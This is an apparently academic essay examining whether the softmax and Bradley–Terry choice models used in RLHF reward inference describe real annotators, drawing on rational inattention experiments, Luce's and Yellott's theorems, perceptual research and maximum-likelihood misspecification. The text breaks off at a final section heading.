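In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, people saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option a paid 50 points either way, while b paid less than a with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51 (40 and 55 points in one version). Counting the balls was hardly worthwhile for such a small gain. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This gave people more reason to count, and anyone who found 51 red balls should choose b. People chose b more often when c was available. Random utility models, including softmax, rule this out because in these models adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Rational inattention allows it, since the new option can also change whether people count.

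In the next experiment, the reward for a correct answer was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added to the chance of winning $40. The general theory requires only that people use what they learn sensibly and become no less accurate as rewards rise, and 81% of participants showed no significant violation. Shannon's cost predicts much more specifically that the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward, so someone who is right 55% of the time for 5 points should be right 98% of the time for 95. Participants typically responded less than this, and their information costs varied widely. A learner that used one β for all participants would therefore misestimate both the differences between them and the effect of the reward on their accuracy.

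Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of one state from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. Participants generally took the change into account. Under Shannon's cost, their confidence in each answer should also have stayed the same until the prior was strong enough for them to stop looking, as in the example of the longer response. The evidence for this pattern was mixed.

In an experiment that varied the difficulty of the choice, one action paid $10 if the number of red balls was in the lower half of a range around 50, and the other paid $10 if it was in the upper half. Shannon's cost implies the same error rate for every number within a half, because the payoffs are the same. But people told 60 red balls from 50 more reliably than 51 from 50.

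In their published article, Dean and Neligh (2023) reach the same conclusion, that people adjust their attention to incentives but not in the way a cost linear in Shannon entropy implies. The data were fitted best by a cost that lets some states be harder to distinguish than others and lets accuracy respond more flexibly to rewards. This supports the idea that errors result from economising on attention, but counts against the specific assumption used to derive softmax from it.

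### Whose payoff the annotator maximises

Dean and Neligh paid people for correct answers. They also kept everyone in the laboratory until the last person had finished, so rushing saved effort but not time. An annotator who earns a flat fee per item gets the same money for either label and can start the next item sooner by rushing. If an item takes a minute and pays $0.30, another minute of reading costs $0.30 in lost earnings, provided there is more work to do. Raising the fee increases that cost but doesn't make a correct label worth more to the annotator.

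The derivation assumes that choosers maximise their own utility. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, applies the theory in this way to Mechanical Turk workers, who decide whether to take a job without knowing how hard they will find it. They maximise their pay adjusted for that personal difficulty. Wang estimates that they take 2.6% of the jobs on offer and would take 12.9% if they knew the difficulty in advance. Information costs were close to zero when the posting described both the type and amount of work. These decisions are about which jobs to accept, not which labels to give, but they show what kind of information a paid worker has reason to acquire.

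If annotators earn a flat fee and have no other motive, both labels have equal utility, so it is optimal to gather no information. Labels would then be arbitrary or habitual. Real annotators agree more often than chance, so most probably have other motives, although a shared habit of choosing the longer response would also produce agreement. Some care about the work, and for them the derivation might connect labels to quality in the way reward inference requires. Others want to avoid rejection or earn a bonus for matching a reference label, so their payoff depends on which label they expect the checker to give.

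Checks also change how to interpret the size of the utility gap. Suppose 1 item in 20 is a hidden check, and a wrong answer on it costs the annotator $2. The expected penalty for an error is $0.10 on every item, whether the worse response is slightly clumsy or dangerous. With an even prior and Shannon's cost, the annotator is equally accurate on every item, and win rates don't show how much better one response is. If accuracy also depends on how easy a difference is to see, as it did with the red balls, win rates measure visibility. Suppose 95% of annotators notice a broken table and 60% notice a wrong drug dose. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the sound response a reward advantage of 2.94 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

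## Random utility: what Gumbel noise and IIA require

The random-utility derivation assumes that people always pick the option that seems best at the moment of choosing, but that how good an option seems varies from moment to moment. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this account in 1927. In his model, an annotator's momentary evaluation of a response is its utility plus a random shock, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The distribution of the shocks determines whether the choices follow the softmax rule.

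### From Gumbel shocks to the softmax rule

The softmax rule follows if the shocks are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution. The probability that a standard Gumbel shock is at most z is exp(−exp(−z)). This distribution peaks at zero and has a longer tail above zero than below, so an option occasionally seems much better than it is but rarely seems much worse.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the standard proof. Suppose the shock to option k happens to be z. Option k then beats option j if j's shock is below u_k − uⱼ + z, which has probability exp(−exp(−z)·exp(uⱼ − u_k)). Since the shocks are independent, the probability that k beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of z, which is exp(−z)·exp(−exp(−z)), and integrating over z gives

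P(option k) = ∫ exp(−z) · exp(−C·exp(−z)) dz, where C = Σⱼ exp(uⱼ − u_k)

The sum C includes option k itself, which contributes 1. Substituting t = exp(−z) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−Ct) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/C. Therefore

P(option k) = 1/C = exp(u_k) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

This is the softmax rule with β = 1. If the shocks have scale s instead of 1, the same steps give β = 1/s, so a single β requires shocks of the same scale for every response and every prompt. At β = 1, each shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28 units of utility.

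With two responses, only the difference between the shocks affects the choice, so anything that shifts both evaluations equally, such as the annotator's mood, cancels out. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks follows the logistic distribution. But two responses that share most of their content probably share much of their noise too, which would make the choice between them more consistent than if the shocks were independent.

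### Why the noise would be Gumbel

Thurstone's best-known model used normal shocks, which lead to the probit link, but he chose them tentatively. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him suggesting that researchers try other distributions and see which leaves the smallest errors.

One argument derives the noise distribution from how a person evaluates an item. Hamilton and colleagues describe 1967 work by Thompson and Singh, who supposed that an item produces many small independent sensations. If the person averages them, the overall impression is approximately normal. If the person goes by the strongest one, it approaches one of three extreme-value distributions, which is the Gumbel for many common kinds of sensation. Annotators plausibly both weigh up many small merits and faults, which by this argument would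 produce normal noise, and go by the most impressive feature, which would produce Gumbel noise.

Most authors who assume Gumbel noise give other reasons. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), a study based on human choices, explains that Gumbel distributions are common because they approximate normal noise and are easier to handle mathematically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* assumes them for RLHF annotators because they are standard in discrete choice models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) does give an empirical reason, which is that the logistic distribution fits real comparisons better than the normal because it has heavier tails. That claim is about how often people get easy comparisons wrong, and it needs to be checked on the annotators in question.

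### Luce's axiom and Yellott's theorem

Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. Under his choice axiom, which *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates in modern notation, the probability of picking A from a set equals the probability that the pick falls in a subset containing A, multiplied by the probability of picking A when only that subset is available.

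Suppose annotators who see three responses pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so they pick A or B 80% of the time. The axiom then requires them to pick A 62.5% of the time when they see only A and B, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The odds of A against B are 5 to 3 in both cases. The axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

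Luce proved that if no probability is zero, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when softmax over some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities. Each option's score can be its log-odds against a reference option, and any option can serve as the reference. As with the maximum-entropy scores, reading these scores as measures of quality requires a further argument.

Yellott's theorem connects the axiom to Thurstone's account. If the shocks are independent and identically distributed, and choices satisfy Luce's axiom for pairs and triples whatever the utilities are, then the shocks must be Gumbel. Triples are necessary because Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that, for pairs alone, the axiom holds exactly when the differences between shocks are logistic, and Yellott proved that other shocks besides Gumbel ones also have logistic differences.

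A simple example is the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, which has its long tail below the peak, as the noise might if annotators judged each response by its worst flaw. Reversing both shocks in a pair leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged, so the predictions for pairs are identical and pairwise labels alone can't distinguish the two kinds of noise. If A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0, A beats B 73% of the time under either distribution. When all three are available, an annotator picks A 58% of the time with Gumbel shocks and 62% with reversed ones.

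Yellott's uniqueness result holds for the Gumbel but does not extend to every distribution. In a later note, Yellott gave two different distributions that make the same predictions for every choice among three objects, which disproved a conjecture in his 1977 paper.

Yellott also showed that, among models with independent shocks, a weaker condition than Luce's is enough to imply Gumbel noise. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk, and the host then puts out ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Only the Gumbel guarantees this, because the largest of ten Gumbel shocks has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by a constant. The largest of ten normal shocks varies less than a single one, so choices become more consistent. A person with normal shocks who chooses coffee over tea 70% of the time when there is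 one cup of each would choose coffee just over 80% of the time when there are ten of each. The example also shows that independence is a strong assumption, because it gives each of ten identical cups its own shock.

### Pairs leave the curve open

IIA requires the odds between two options to be the same in every choice set that contains both. If annotators see only two responses at a time, each pair appears in only one set, so any increasing link function satisfies the axiom. This is why Pitis's theorem requires at least three options.

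The proof for three options shows which step fails in pairwise labelling. Suppose the odds of one option against another are a function ψ(d) of only their utility gap d. When a person chooses from A, B and C together, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, because all three are ratios of probabilities from the same choice. So ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) for any two gaps, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. In pairwise labelling, the three odds come from three separate choices, so they need not multiply in this way.

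The logistic curve would follow if annotators satisfied IIA when choosing among three responses and had the same odds for a pair when the third was absent. But this is an assumption about how people choose among three responses, and pairwise data contain no such choices.

### Log-odds must add across pairs

If choices follow the logistic curve, log-odds must add along a chain of comparisons, which can be tested. Under the probit link, the corresponding normal scores add instead.

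The logistic and probit models often give nearly the same predictions. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. The logistic model predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and the probit model predicts 85.3%. Even an experimenter who knew the first two rates exactly would need about 8,000 repeats of the third comparison for this difference to reach two standard errors, and about 16,000 for an 80% chance of detecting it with a conventional test.

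The curves differ more when preferences are strong. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the logistic model predicts that C beats A 0.28% of the time, and the probit model predicts 0.05%. About 2,000 repeats would usually be enough to tell these apart. But annotators who click at random on 1% of comparisons will pick the worse response that way on 0.5% of all comparisons. That is more errors than either model predicts, so careless clicks could easily hide the difference.

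Rating scales for language models depend on this part of the curve. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses votes from a French site for comparing chatbots, follows the convention that a gap of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1. If model A is rated 400 points above model B, and B is rated 400 points above model C, the ratings imply odds of 100 to 1 that A beats C, even if nobody has compared the two. Under a probit link, two gaps that each meant odds of 10 to 1 would together imply odds of about 260 to 1.

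A larger study can combine evidence from many pairs. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a formal test of whether comparisons fit a particular curve. Misfit here is the typical difference between the true win rates and the closest ones the curve can produce. When people compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Doubling the number of items therefore helps as much as doubling the number of times each pair is compared, although it also increases the number of pairs.

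Such a test needs comparisons that form loops, such as A against B, B against C and A against C. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are no loops, and rewards can be chosen to make any curve fit any set of win rates. The reward network adds a constraint by giving similar responses similar rewards, but a poor fit could then come from how the network represents similarity rather than from the curve.

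### What happens with more than two options

Gumbel and normal noise are easier to distinguish when people choose among more options. In *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023) used this to compare softmax with a signal-detection model in two memory experiments. In the signal-detection model, each option produces a memory signal with normal noise, and the person picks the option with the strongest signal. The model's parameter d′ is the average advantage of the correct option, in standard deviations of the noise. What people remember should not depend on how many options they later see, so a good model's parameter should stay the same as the number of options changes.

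In the first experiment, 30 students saw four coloured circles for one second. After a short delay, they had to pick the colour of one of the circles from 2, 4, 8 or 16 options. In the second, another 30 students saw five photographs in quick succession and then had to pick out the one they had seen from 2, 4 or 8 objects. Robinson and colleagues fitted each model separately for each number of options and averaged the estimates over participants:

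| Task | Number of options | Softmax β | Signal-detection d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2 | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Colours | 4 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| Colours | 8 | 2.85 | 1.98 |
| Colours | 16 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| Objects | 2 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| Objects | 4 | 1.96 | 1.49 |
| Objects | 8 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

β rose by 27% in the colour task and by 35% in the object task. d′ was more stable but not constant, rising by 13% in the object task. The two models fitted the data equally well when their parameters could change with the number of options. When each parameter had to stay fixed, the signal-detection model fitted significantly better in both experiments, though the average advantage was small, at about 3 units of log-likelihood per person for colours and 1 for objects.

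In the object task, a person with the average β for two options picks the right object 85% of the time. If β stayed the same, softmax would predict 44% accuracy with eight options, but the β fitted to the eight-option trials implies 59%. Keeping d′ fixed instead predicts 53%, which is closer but still too low. The softmax prediction is lower because Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, so each additional wrong option has a substantial chance of producing a very strong signal.

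Other evidence is mixed. In 1985, Treisman and Faulkner ran a similar test using sounds with six participants, and found that β rose with the number of options while d′ fell. Robinson and colleagues consider this result ambiguous because participants had to hold more sounds in memory when there were more options. Their own results conflict with a 2021 analysis by Klaus Oberauer, which favoured softmax. They object that Oberauer judged the models only on how well they fitted the data, not on whether their parameters stayed constant. This is a fair reason to run the constancy test, but it does not explain why softmax fitted better in Oberauer's comparison.

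These experiments provide little evidence on whether the Bradley–Terry model fits pairwise labels, because the two models are almost indistinguishable with two options. The tasks also had correct answers and tested memory for things seen briefly, whereas an annotator can usually reread both responses before judging. The results matter more when developers ask annotators to pick the best of several responses. If annotators behaved like the participants in the object task, the same difference in quality would produce a reward gap of 1.71 from pairwise choices and 2.30 from choices among eight. A developer who combined the two kinds of data with a single β would treat the discrepancy between these gaps as a difference in reward.

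### Whether annotators' log-odds add

No published study appears to have tested additivity directly by having the same annotators compare the same three model outputs many times. The Arena study by Bakshi and colleagues tested it for whole language models, combining votes from many people on many prompts.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* comes closer to testing individual responses. It adds the log-odds around a loop of three comparisons: A against B, B against C, and C against A. A single set of rewards can reproduce the win rates only if this total is zero. In a constructed example where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, the total is 3·ln 2, about 2.08. The study measured the resulting misfit in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. The misfit grew as the reward model distinguished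 more finely between items. Some of the growth could be sampling noise, since finer distinctions leave fewer judgments for each pair.

The study also combines judgments from different people, so it can't show whether any one person's log-odds add. Suppose half of the annotators follow the logistic curve with log-odds of 2 for A over B and for B over C, and the other half choose at random. A then beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. If the log-odds of these combined rates added, A would beat C 83% of the time. It does so only 74% of the time, even though the log-odds add perfectly for every annotator. This 9-point gap is more than ten times the difference between the logistic and probit predictions in the 70% example.

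A direct test could realistically detect only large failures. With 500 independent labels on each of three pairs, and win rates near those in the 70% example, an experimenter could detect a departure of about 5 percentage points from the logistic prediction, but could not tell the logistic from the probit curve. Even 500 independent labels per pair would be hard to collect, because an annotator who sees the same pair repeatedly will probably remember their earlier answer. Using a different person for each label avoids that problem, but then differences between people can make the log-odds fail to add.

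## Can an optimality argument support a claim about how people choose?

A proof that softmax is the best rule for an idealised chooser is evidence about annotators only when combined with another premise, such as that people tend to do what is best for them. Psychologists and economists have defended several such premises and argued about them for decades.

### People as adapted to their tasks

The psychologist John Anderson gave the idea its best-known form in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). In his method, rational analysis, a researcher works out what a mental process is for and what environment it operates in, derives the behaviour that would work best there, and compares it with what people do. Memory is the standard example. Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that the longer a word had been absent from newspaper headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day,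 and that the decline followed a curve much like the one for human forgetting. A memory that kept items available according to how likely a person was to need them would therefore forget roughly as people do.

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths also took into account the effort of thinking, asking how a person would best use limited time and mental capacity. For example, people who estimate an unknown quantity tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen. On the resource-rational account, people start from that number, adjust it in small steps, and stop when the extra accuracy from another step would not be worth the time and effort.

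Rational inattention has the same structure, which gives the best case for applying softmax to annotators. People have spent their lives deciding how much thought a choice deserves, so a rule that balances effort against accuracy seems a better first hypothesis to test than an arbitrary curve. But in both rational analysis and its resource-rational version, the researcher then compares the hypothesis with data and revises the assumptions. Without that comparison, the optimality of softmax doesn't establish that people choose that way.

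How plausible the hypothesis is before we see any data depends on how well people are adapted to the task. Annotators have had plenty of practice at some parts of it, such as reading an email and judging whether it would annoy the recipient. They have had much less practice at weighing helpfulness against harmlessness under a company's written guidelines, and they rarely find out whether their labels were right.

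Experience of a job does not guarantee a good balance between effort and accuracy. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes studies in which people searched for rare targets, such as tumours in mammograms or weapons in luggage. Even trained doctors and airport screeners missed too many targets, although participants in such studies can typically take as long as they like. In two of the studies, people searched for longer and missed fewer targets after a block of trials with common targets and feedback. Annotators usually don't get that kind of feedback.

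Adaptation to everyday life can also cause errors in a new task. In many perceptual experiments, people tend to repeat their answer from the previous trial. A common explanation is that what people see now usually resembles what they saw a moment ago, so relying on the recent past is sensible. When the experimenter shuffles the images, the habit only adds errors. Annotators could be well adapted to ordinary judgments and still violate the assumptions of softmax when they label a shuffled queue of unrelated prompts.

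### Evidence from perception, and the replies

Rahnev and Denison found reports of suboptimal performance in virtually every class of perceptual task they reviewed, even though perception should be one of the easier cases for the adaptation argument. People practise it all day, and researchers can often calculate the best response. Rahnev and Denison also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, with 480 trials on each of four days. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer, though with 480 trials a split of about 55 to 45 is enough to reach significance. Each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day. The group average in such tasks usually looks close to optimal, so a test on pooled answers could miss biases that most individuals have.

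Two of their other findings bear on the idea that people economise on effort optimally. When experimenters made one answer worth more than the other, people usually shifted towards it by less than would have maximised their earnings. People also spent longer on hard items than on easy ones in tasks where doing the opposite would have maximised their total reward.

A defender can reply that "optimal" means the best a person can do given their limitations, including internal ones such as memory, and that researchers don't yet know these limitations well enough to call anyone suboptimal. This is a fair reply to the claim that perception is suboptimal. But if the limitations are unknown, nobody knows which rule would be optimal for an annotator either, so the reply can't support softmax in particular.

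Rahnev and Denison make a related point using the complete class theorem. Once a researcher has fixed how the evidence arises and how bad each error is, any given decision rule is optimal under some prior belief. For example, stopping reading is optimal for an annotator who is already confident enough that the longer response is better. On one definition of optimality that Rahnev and Denison discuss, even a person who closes their eyes and guesses is optimal, because guessing is as good as any other rule for someone with no information. The claim that people choose optimally therefore rules nothing out until somebody specifies, independently of their choices, what they believe and how bad each error is for them.

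Critics had already raised this problem for Bayesian models of the mind, in which people combine prior beliefs with evidence according to probability theory. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) distinguish "Bayesian Fundamentalism", which neglects psychological mechanisms, from an "Enlightenment" that combines them with rational analysis. In an earlier article, they argued that modellers rarely measured the environment to which behaviour was supposedly adapted. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on that article, describes a wider tendency to call judgments optimal once the data are known. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", because a modeller can adjust the prior, the loss function and the assumed noise until the optimal rule matches the data.

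Research on perceptual biases shows how much freedom modellers have. Some have attributed biases towards what people expect to a prior. Perception can also be biased away from recent experience. For example, after a person stares at a tilted line, a vertical one seems to lean the other way. Other modellers have attributed these biases to a sensory system that adjusts its range efficiently. Both explanations may be right, but together they can accommodate a bias in either direction.

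In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied that nobody practises the fundamentalism that Jones and Love describe. They wrote that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms, pay attention to the structure of the environment, and compare rival models rigorously. Griffiths and others similarly answered Bowers and Davis that they were not trying to show that people are optimal. These replies defend the research programme persuasively, but the programme they describe relies on tests. If its leading members do not treat optimality as established, an AI developer can't cite their work as a reason to assume it.

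### What "as if" success would mean

The economist Milton Friedman offered a defence that doesn't require people to be optimal. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. The player doesn't calculate these paths, but a theory that assumes he does can still predict his shots well. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are.

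This defence works if the goal is to predict labels. A developer who wants to know how a group of annotators will answer the next thousand comparisons can use softmax as long as it predicts well, even though the annotators don't compute exponentials in their heads.

Reward inference, however, works backwards from labels to utilities. Suppose a billiard player pulls every shot slightly to the left. A theory that treats him as aiming perfectly at a point left of the pocket will predict where the balls go, but it will be wrong about what he wanted. A machine built to aim at that point would miss the pocket every time. Similarly, a reward that combines quality with length can predict every label and still be a wrong measure of how good the responses are.

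An economist might argue that utility is only a summary of choices, so an "as if" model succeeds fully once it matches the labels. A developer who accepts this can no longer say that a higher reward means a better response, only that annotators working under the same conditions would pick that response more often.

Applied consistently, Friedman's standard requires a harder test. A reward model is meant to identify responses that people would consider better, including new ones that a system produces after training on that reward. It should therefore predict the judgments that well-informed people with enough time would make about those responses. Held-out labels collected from the same annotators in the same way can't test this because they contain the same biases as the training data.

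### Good fit and the underlying process

Even when an optimal rule predicts people's choices well, it can remain unclear how they made them. Shan Shen and Wei Ji Ma showed this in *A detailed comparison of optimality and simplicity in perceptual decision making* (2016). They chose a visual task in which the optimal rule was complicated and made different predictions from many simple ones. The optimal rule fitted well and all the simple rules they tested failed, but several complicated suboptimal rules fitted so well that the data could not distinguish them from the optimal one.

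This is some of the best evidence for optimality models. Shen and Ma also found that suboptimal rules fitted better the more closely their predictions on individual trials matched the optimal rule's, which suggests that the optimal rule was near the truth. But the comparison depended on the experimenters knowing the correct answer and controlling the evidence. Researchers who study preferences between two chatbot responses have to estimate the utilities from the same choices they use to test the rule, so more rules can fit.

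In some cases, no amount of choice data could distinguish between the explanations. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) compares three models of a person who makes mistakes. In each, v(x) is the value of option x and F(A) is a positive number that can vary with the choice set A.

- In the information-processing model, reducing randomness has a cost, equal to F(A) times the fall in entropy from the level for purely random choice. The person maximises expected value minus this cost.
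- In the neural model, the brain divides each value by F(A), adds independent Gumbel noise, and picks the option with the highest total. The division step, called normalisation, is based on recordings of neural activity in primates.
- The third model is a relaxed version of IIA. It requires the odds between two options to match across choice sets only after a transformation specific to each set, such as raising them to the power F(A).

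Steverson and colleagues prove that the three models are equivalent, so choice probabilities that fit one fit them all. All three lead to a softmax rule with β = 1/F(A), which reduces to plain softmax with ordinary IIA if F is the same for every choice set. Steverson and colleagues reasonably regard the models as complementary, with one explaining why mistakes occur, another how the brain produces them, and the third what the resulting behaviour looks like. But because the models are equivalent, even perfect softmax choices would not show whether a person was economising on effort, as the optimality argument assumes, or had a noisy brain.

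The factor F also affects what a learner can infer from choices. Many studies of normalisation set F to a constant plus the sum of the values on offer. With a constant of 1, a person choosing between options worth 10 and 8 has F = 19, so the log-odds for the better one are 2/19, or about 0.11. For options worth 3 and 1, F is 5 and the log-odds are 0.40. The person picks the better option 53% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The gap in value is 2 in both cases, but a learner who assumed a constant β would infer that the second gap was 3.8 times as large. If F could take any value for each pair, a learner could infer only which option was better from pairwise choices, because a suitable F could turn any positive gap into any positive log-odds.

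Steverson and colleagues also cite direct evidence about the formula, a 2006 survey by Jörg Rieskamp, Jerome Busemeyer and Barbara Mellers of experiments on two kinds of consistency. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The weak version requires only that they pick A over C at least half the time. The survey found that violations of the strong condition were frequent and occurred in many circumstances, while violations of the weak one were rare. The Bradley–Terry model with fixed utilities and a fixed β implies the strong condition, as does the same model with any other increasing link function. So people's choices in these experiments usually supported a consistent ranking but often did not fit a single increasing function of utility gaps.

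### Whether the derivations agree independently

Several derivations lead to the softmax formula. Pitis lists them by field and treats their agreement as evidence of the rule's "structural importance". The agreement would support a claim about people if each derivation relied on different evidence about them, but most rely on one of two assumptions. Luce and Pitis assume IIA, and Yellott uses it to show that independent noise must be Gumbel. Maximum entropy, the free-energy account and rational inattention use Shannon's measure of information for either the modeller's uncertainty or the chooser's costs.

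These two assumptions are closely related. Suppose a person chooses probabilities pᵢ to maximise Σ pᵢuᵢ − Σ c(pᵢ), where c is some cost function. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives uᵢ − c′(pᵢ) = μ for every option. For any two options, A and B, it follows that

c′(p_A) − c′(p_B) = u_A − u_B

IIA requires the left-hand side to depend only on the ratio p_A/p_B, however much probability the other options take up. This is true only if c′ is a logarithm. Integrating c′ gives c(p) = (1/β)·p ln p, plus a term that doesn't affect the choice, so the total cost is Shannon entropy with its sign reversed. Pitis credits the general result to a 2015 paper by Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki.

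Pitis also illustrates the connection numerically with a family of entropies indexed by q. The simulation fixed the utilities of two options at 1 and 0, and drew the utilities of the other options at random 500 times for each value of q. The log-odds between the two fixed options stayed constant only at q = 1, where the entropy is Shannon's.

In this family of models, assuming Shannon entropy is therefore equivalent to assuming IIA. If people violate IIA, that counts against all these accounts as explanations of plain softmax choice. Gumbel noise could provide more independent support if researchers had direct evidence for it, such as evidence that annotators respond to the strongest of many impressions.

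The three derivations also differ in what they imply about a change in pay, even when they assign identical probabilities to today's labels. Suppose a developer doubles the payment for each correct label. If annotators make errors because they are conserving attention, they should become more accurate. If the errors come from a fixed amount of noise in how good each response seems, accuracy should stay the same. The maximum-entropy derivation gives no prediction until the modeller learns the new average utility.

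### Axioms for agents and hypotheses about people

Pitis wants a principled reason for an artificial agent to choose randomly, which ordinary expected-utility theory doesn't provide. A softmax agent with β = 1 and a single option worth 1 has an expected utility of 1. Adding a second option worth 0 reduces this to 0.73, because the agent now sometimes picks the worse option. If only expected utility counted, the agent would be better off without the second option.

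Pitis avoids this by treating chance and choice differently. Expected-utility theory applies to random events in the environment, but the agent also values being able to choose. In the example, that ability is worth 0.58, the entropy of the agent's choice, so having both options is worth 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, more than the better option alone. Under one of the axioms, the probability of choosing an option depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that option disappeared. The agent would lose 1.31 without the better option, and it chooses that option with probability 1 − exp(−1.31) = 0.73.

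Designers may have good reasons to want an agent like this. Pitis points out that under IIA they can add or remove actions without recalibrating the agent's preferences among the rest. But Pitis also describes the axiom linking value to choice as a strong assumption, and acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain why choice is valuable. A designer can still build an agent that values choice, but the theorem provides no evidence on whether an annotator gains anything from being able to pick the worse response, which is an empirical question.

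If a person's odds of choosing one option over another change when a third becomes available, Luce's theory of human choice is wrong about that person. The change would not refute Pitis's theorem, because it would show only that the person does not choose as an agent should under the axioms. A developer who cites the theorem to support a reward model needs a claim about how people actually choose, like Luce's, and that claim has to hold up in tests on annotators.

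## What reward inference recovers when the choice model is wrong

When annotators depart from the softmax rule, maximum likelihood still fits a reward function to their labels. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data, and the econometrician Halbert White published a standard treatment in 1982. Roughly, as labels accumulate, the estimate converges to the parameters whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities. How much can be inferred about utility from the resulting reward depends on how closeness is measured.

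### The closest model the learner can represent

For a single pair, let p be the true probability that annotators choose A and q the probability that the model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard identity that explains why maximum likelihood minimizes it. The expected loss on a label equals the label's entropy plus the divergence. The entropy depends only on the annotators, so the learner can reduce its expected loss only by reducing the divergence.

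Over a whole dataset, the learner minimises Σ nᵢⱼ KL(pᵢⱼ‖qᵢⱼ), where nᵢⱼ is the number of times annotators compared responses i and j. If some set of rewards matches every true probability, the sum can reach zero and the weights nᵢⱼ don't affect the solution. If no set does, some errors remain, and they are larger on pairs that annotators rarely compared.

The KL divergence also penalizes underestimating a rare choice more than overestimating it. It is 0.14 nats when the model predicts 1% for a choice annotators make 10% of the time, but 0.07 when the model predicts 10% for a choice they make 1% of the time. Minimizing it therefore discourages confident predictions that even a few labels contradict. If some annotators click at random, the learner infers smaller reward gaps to account for their clicks.

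### When the order of utilities survives

Let rᵢ be the reward that the learner gives response i. The derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to rᵢ is Σⱼ nᵢⱼ[pᵢⱼ − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)]. At the best fit it is zero, so

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

Under the win-count constraint from the maximum-entropy derivation, the number of wins the Bradley–Terry model predicts for each response equals its expected number of wins with real annotators, even if the model is wrong about every individual pair.

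Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often and that their choices follow one increasing link function F, so that pᵢⱼ = F(uᵢ − uⱼ). If A has higher utility than B, A beats each other response more often than B does, and it beats B more than half the time, so A has more total wins. The logistic curve is also increasing, so by the same reasoning, a response with more predicted wins must have a higher reward. Since predicted and actual wins match, A gets a higher reward than B.

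This result supports Sun and colleagues' argument that a developer who only wants to pick the best response can tolerate the wrong curve. The result holds even if no single curve describes all the choices, provided that the better response in any pair wins more than half the time and does at least as well as the other against every third response. This condition is essentially strong stochastic transitivity. People often violate it, but the order of the rewards depends only on total wins, so a few violations need not change that order. The rewards rank responses by whatever drives the choices, including any shared preference for longer responses.

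Reward inference recovers the spacing between rewards less reliably than their order. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities 6, 1 and 0, and annotators follow the logistic curve with β = 1 except on a random 20% of comparisons, where they click without reading. B then beats C 68% of the time, and A beats B 89% of the time and C 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of 2.52, 0.65 and 0. The order is right, but the upper gap is 2.9 times the lower one instead of 5 times, and rescaling β can't correct this because it changes both gaps by the same factor.

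This error can change what a system learns to do. Suppose the system can either give answer B every time or attempt something harder that produces A one time in five and C otherwise. The attempt has an average utility of 1.2, compared with 1 for B, but its average fitted reward is 0.50, compared with 0.65 for B. A system trained on the fitted reward would therefore learn to give B every time, which is the worse strategy, even though the fitted reward ranks the three responses correctly.

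### Uneven comparisons and cycles

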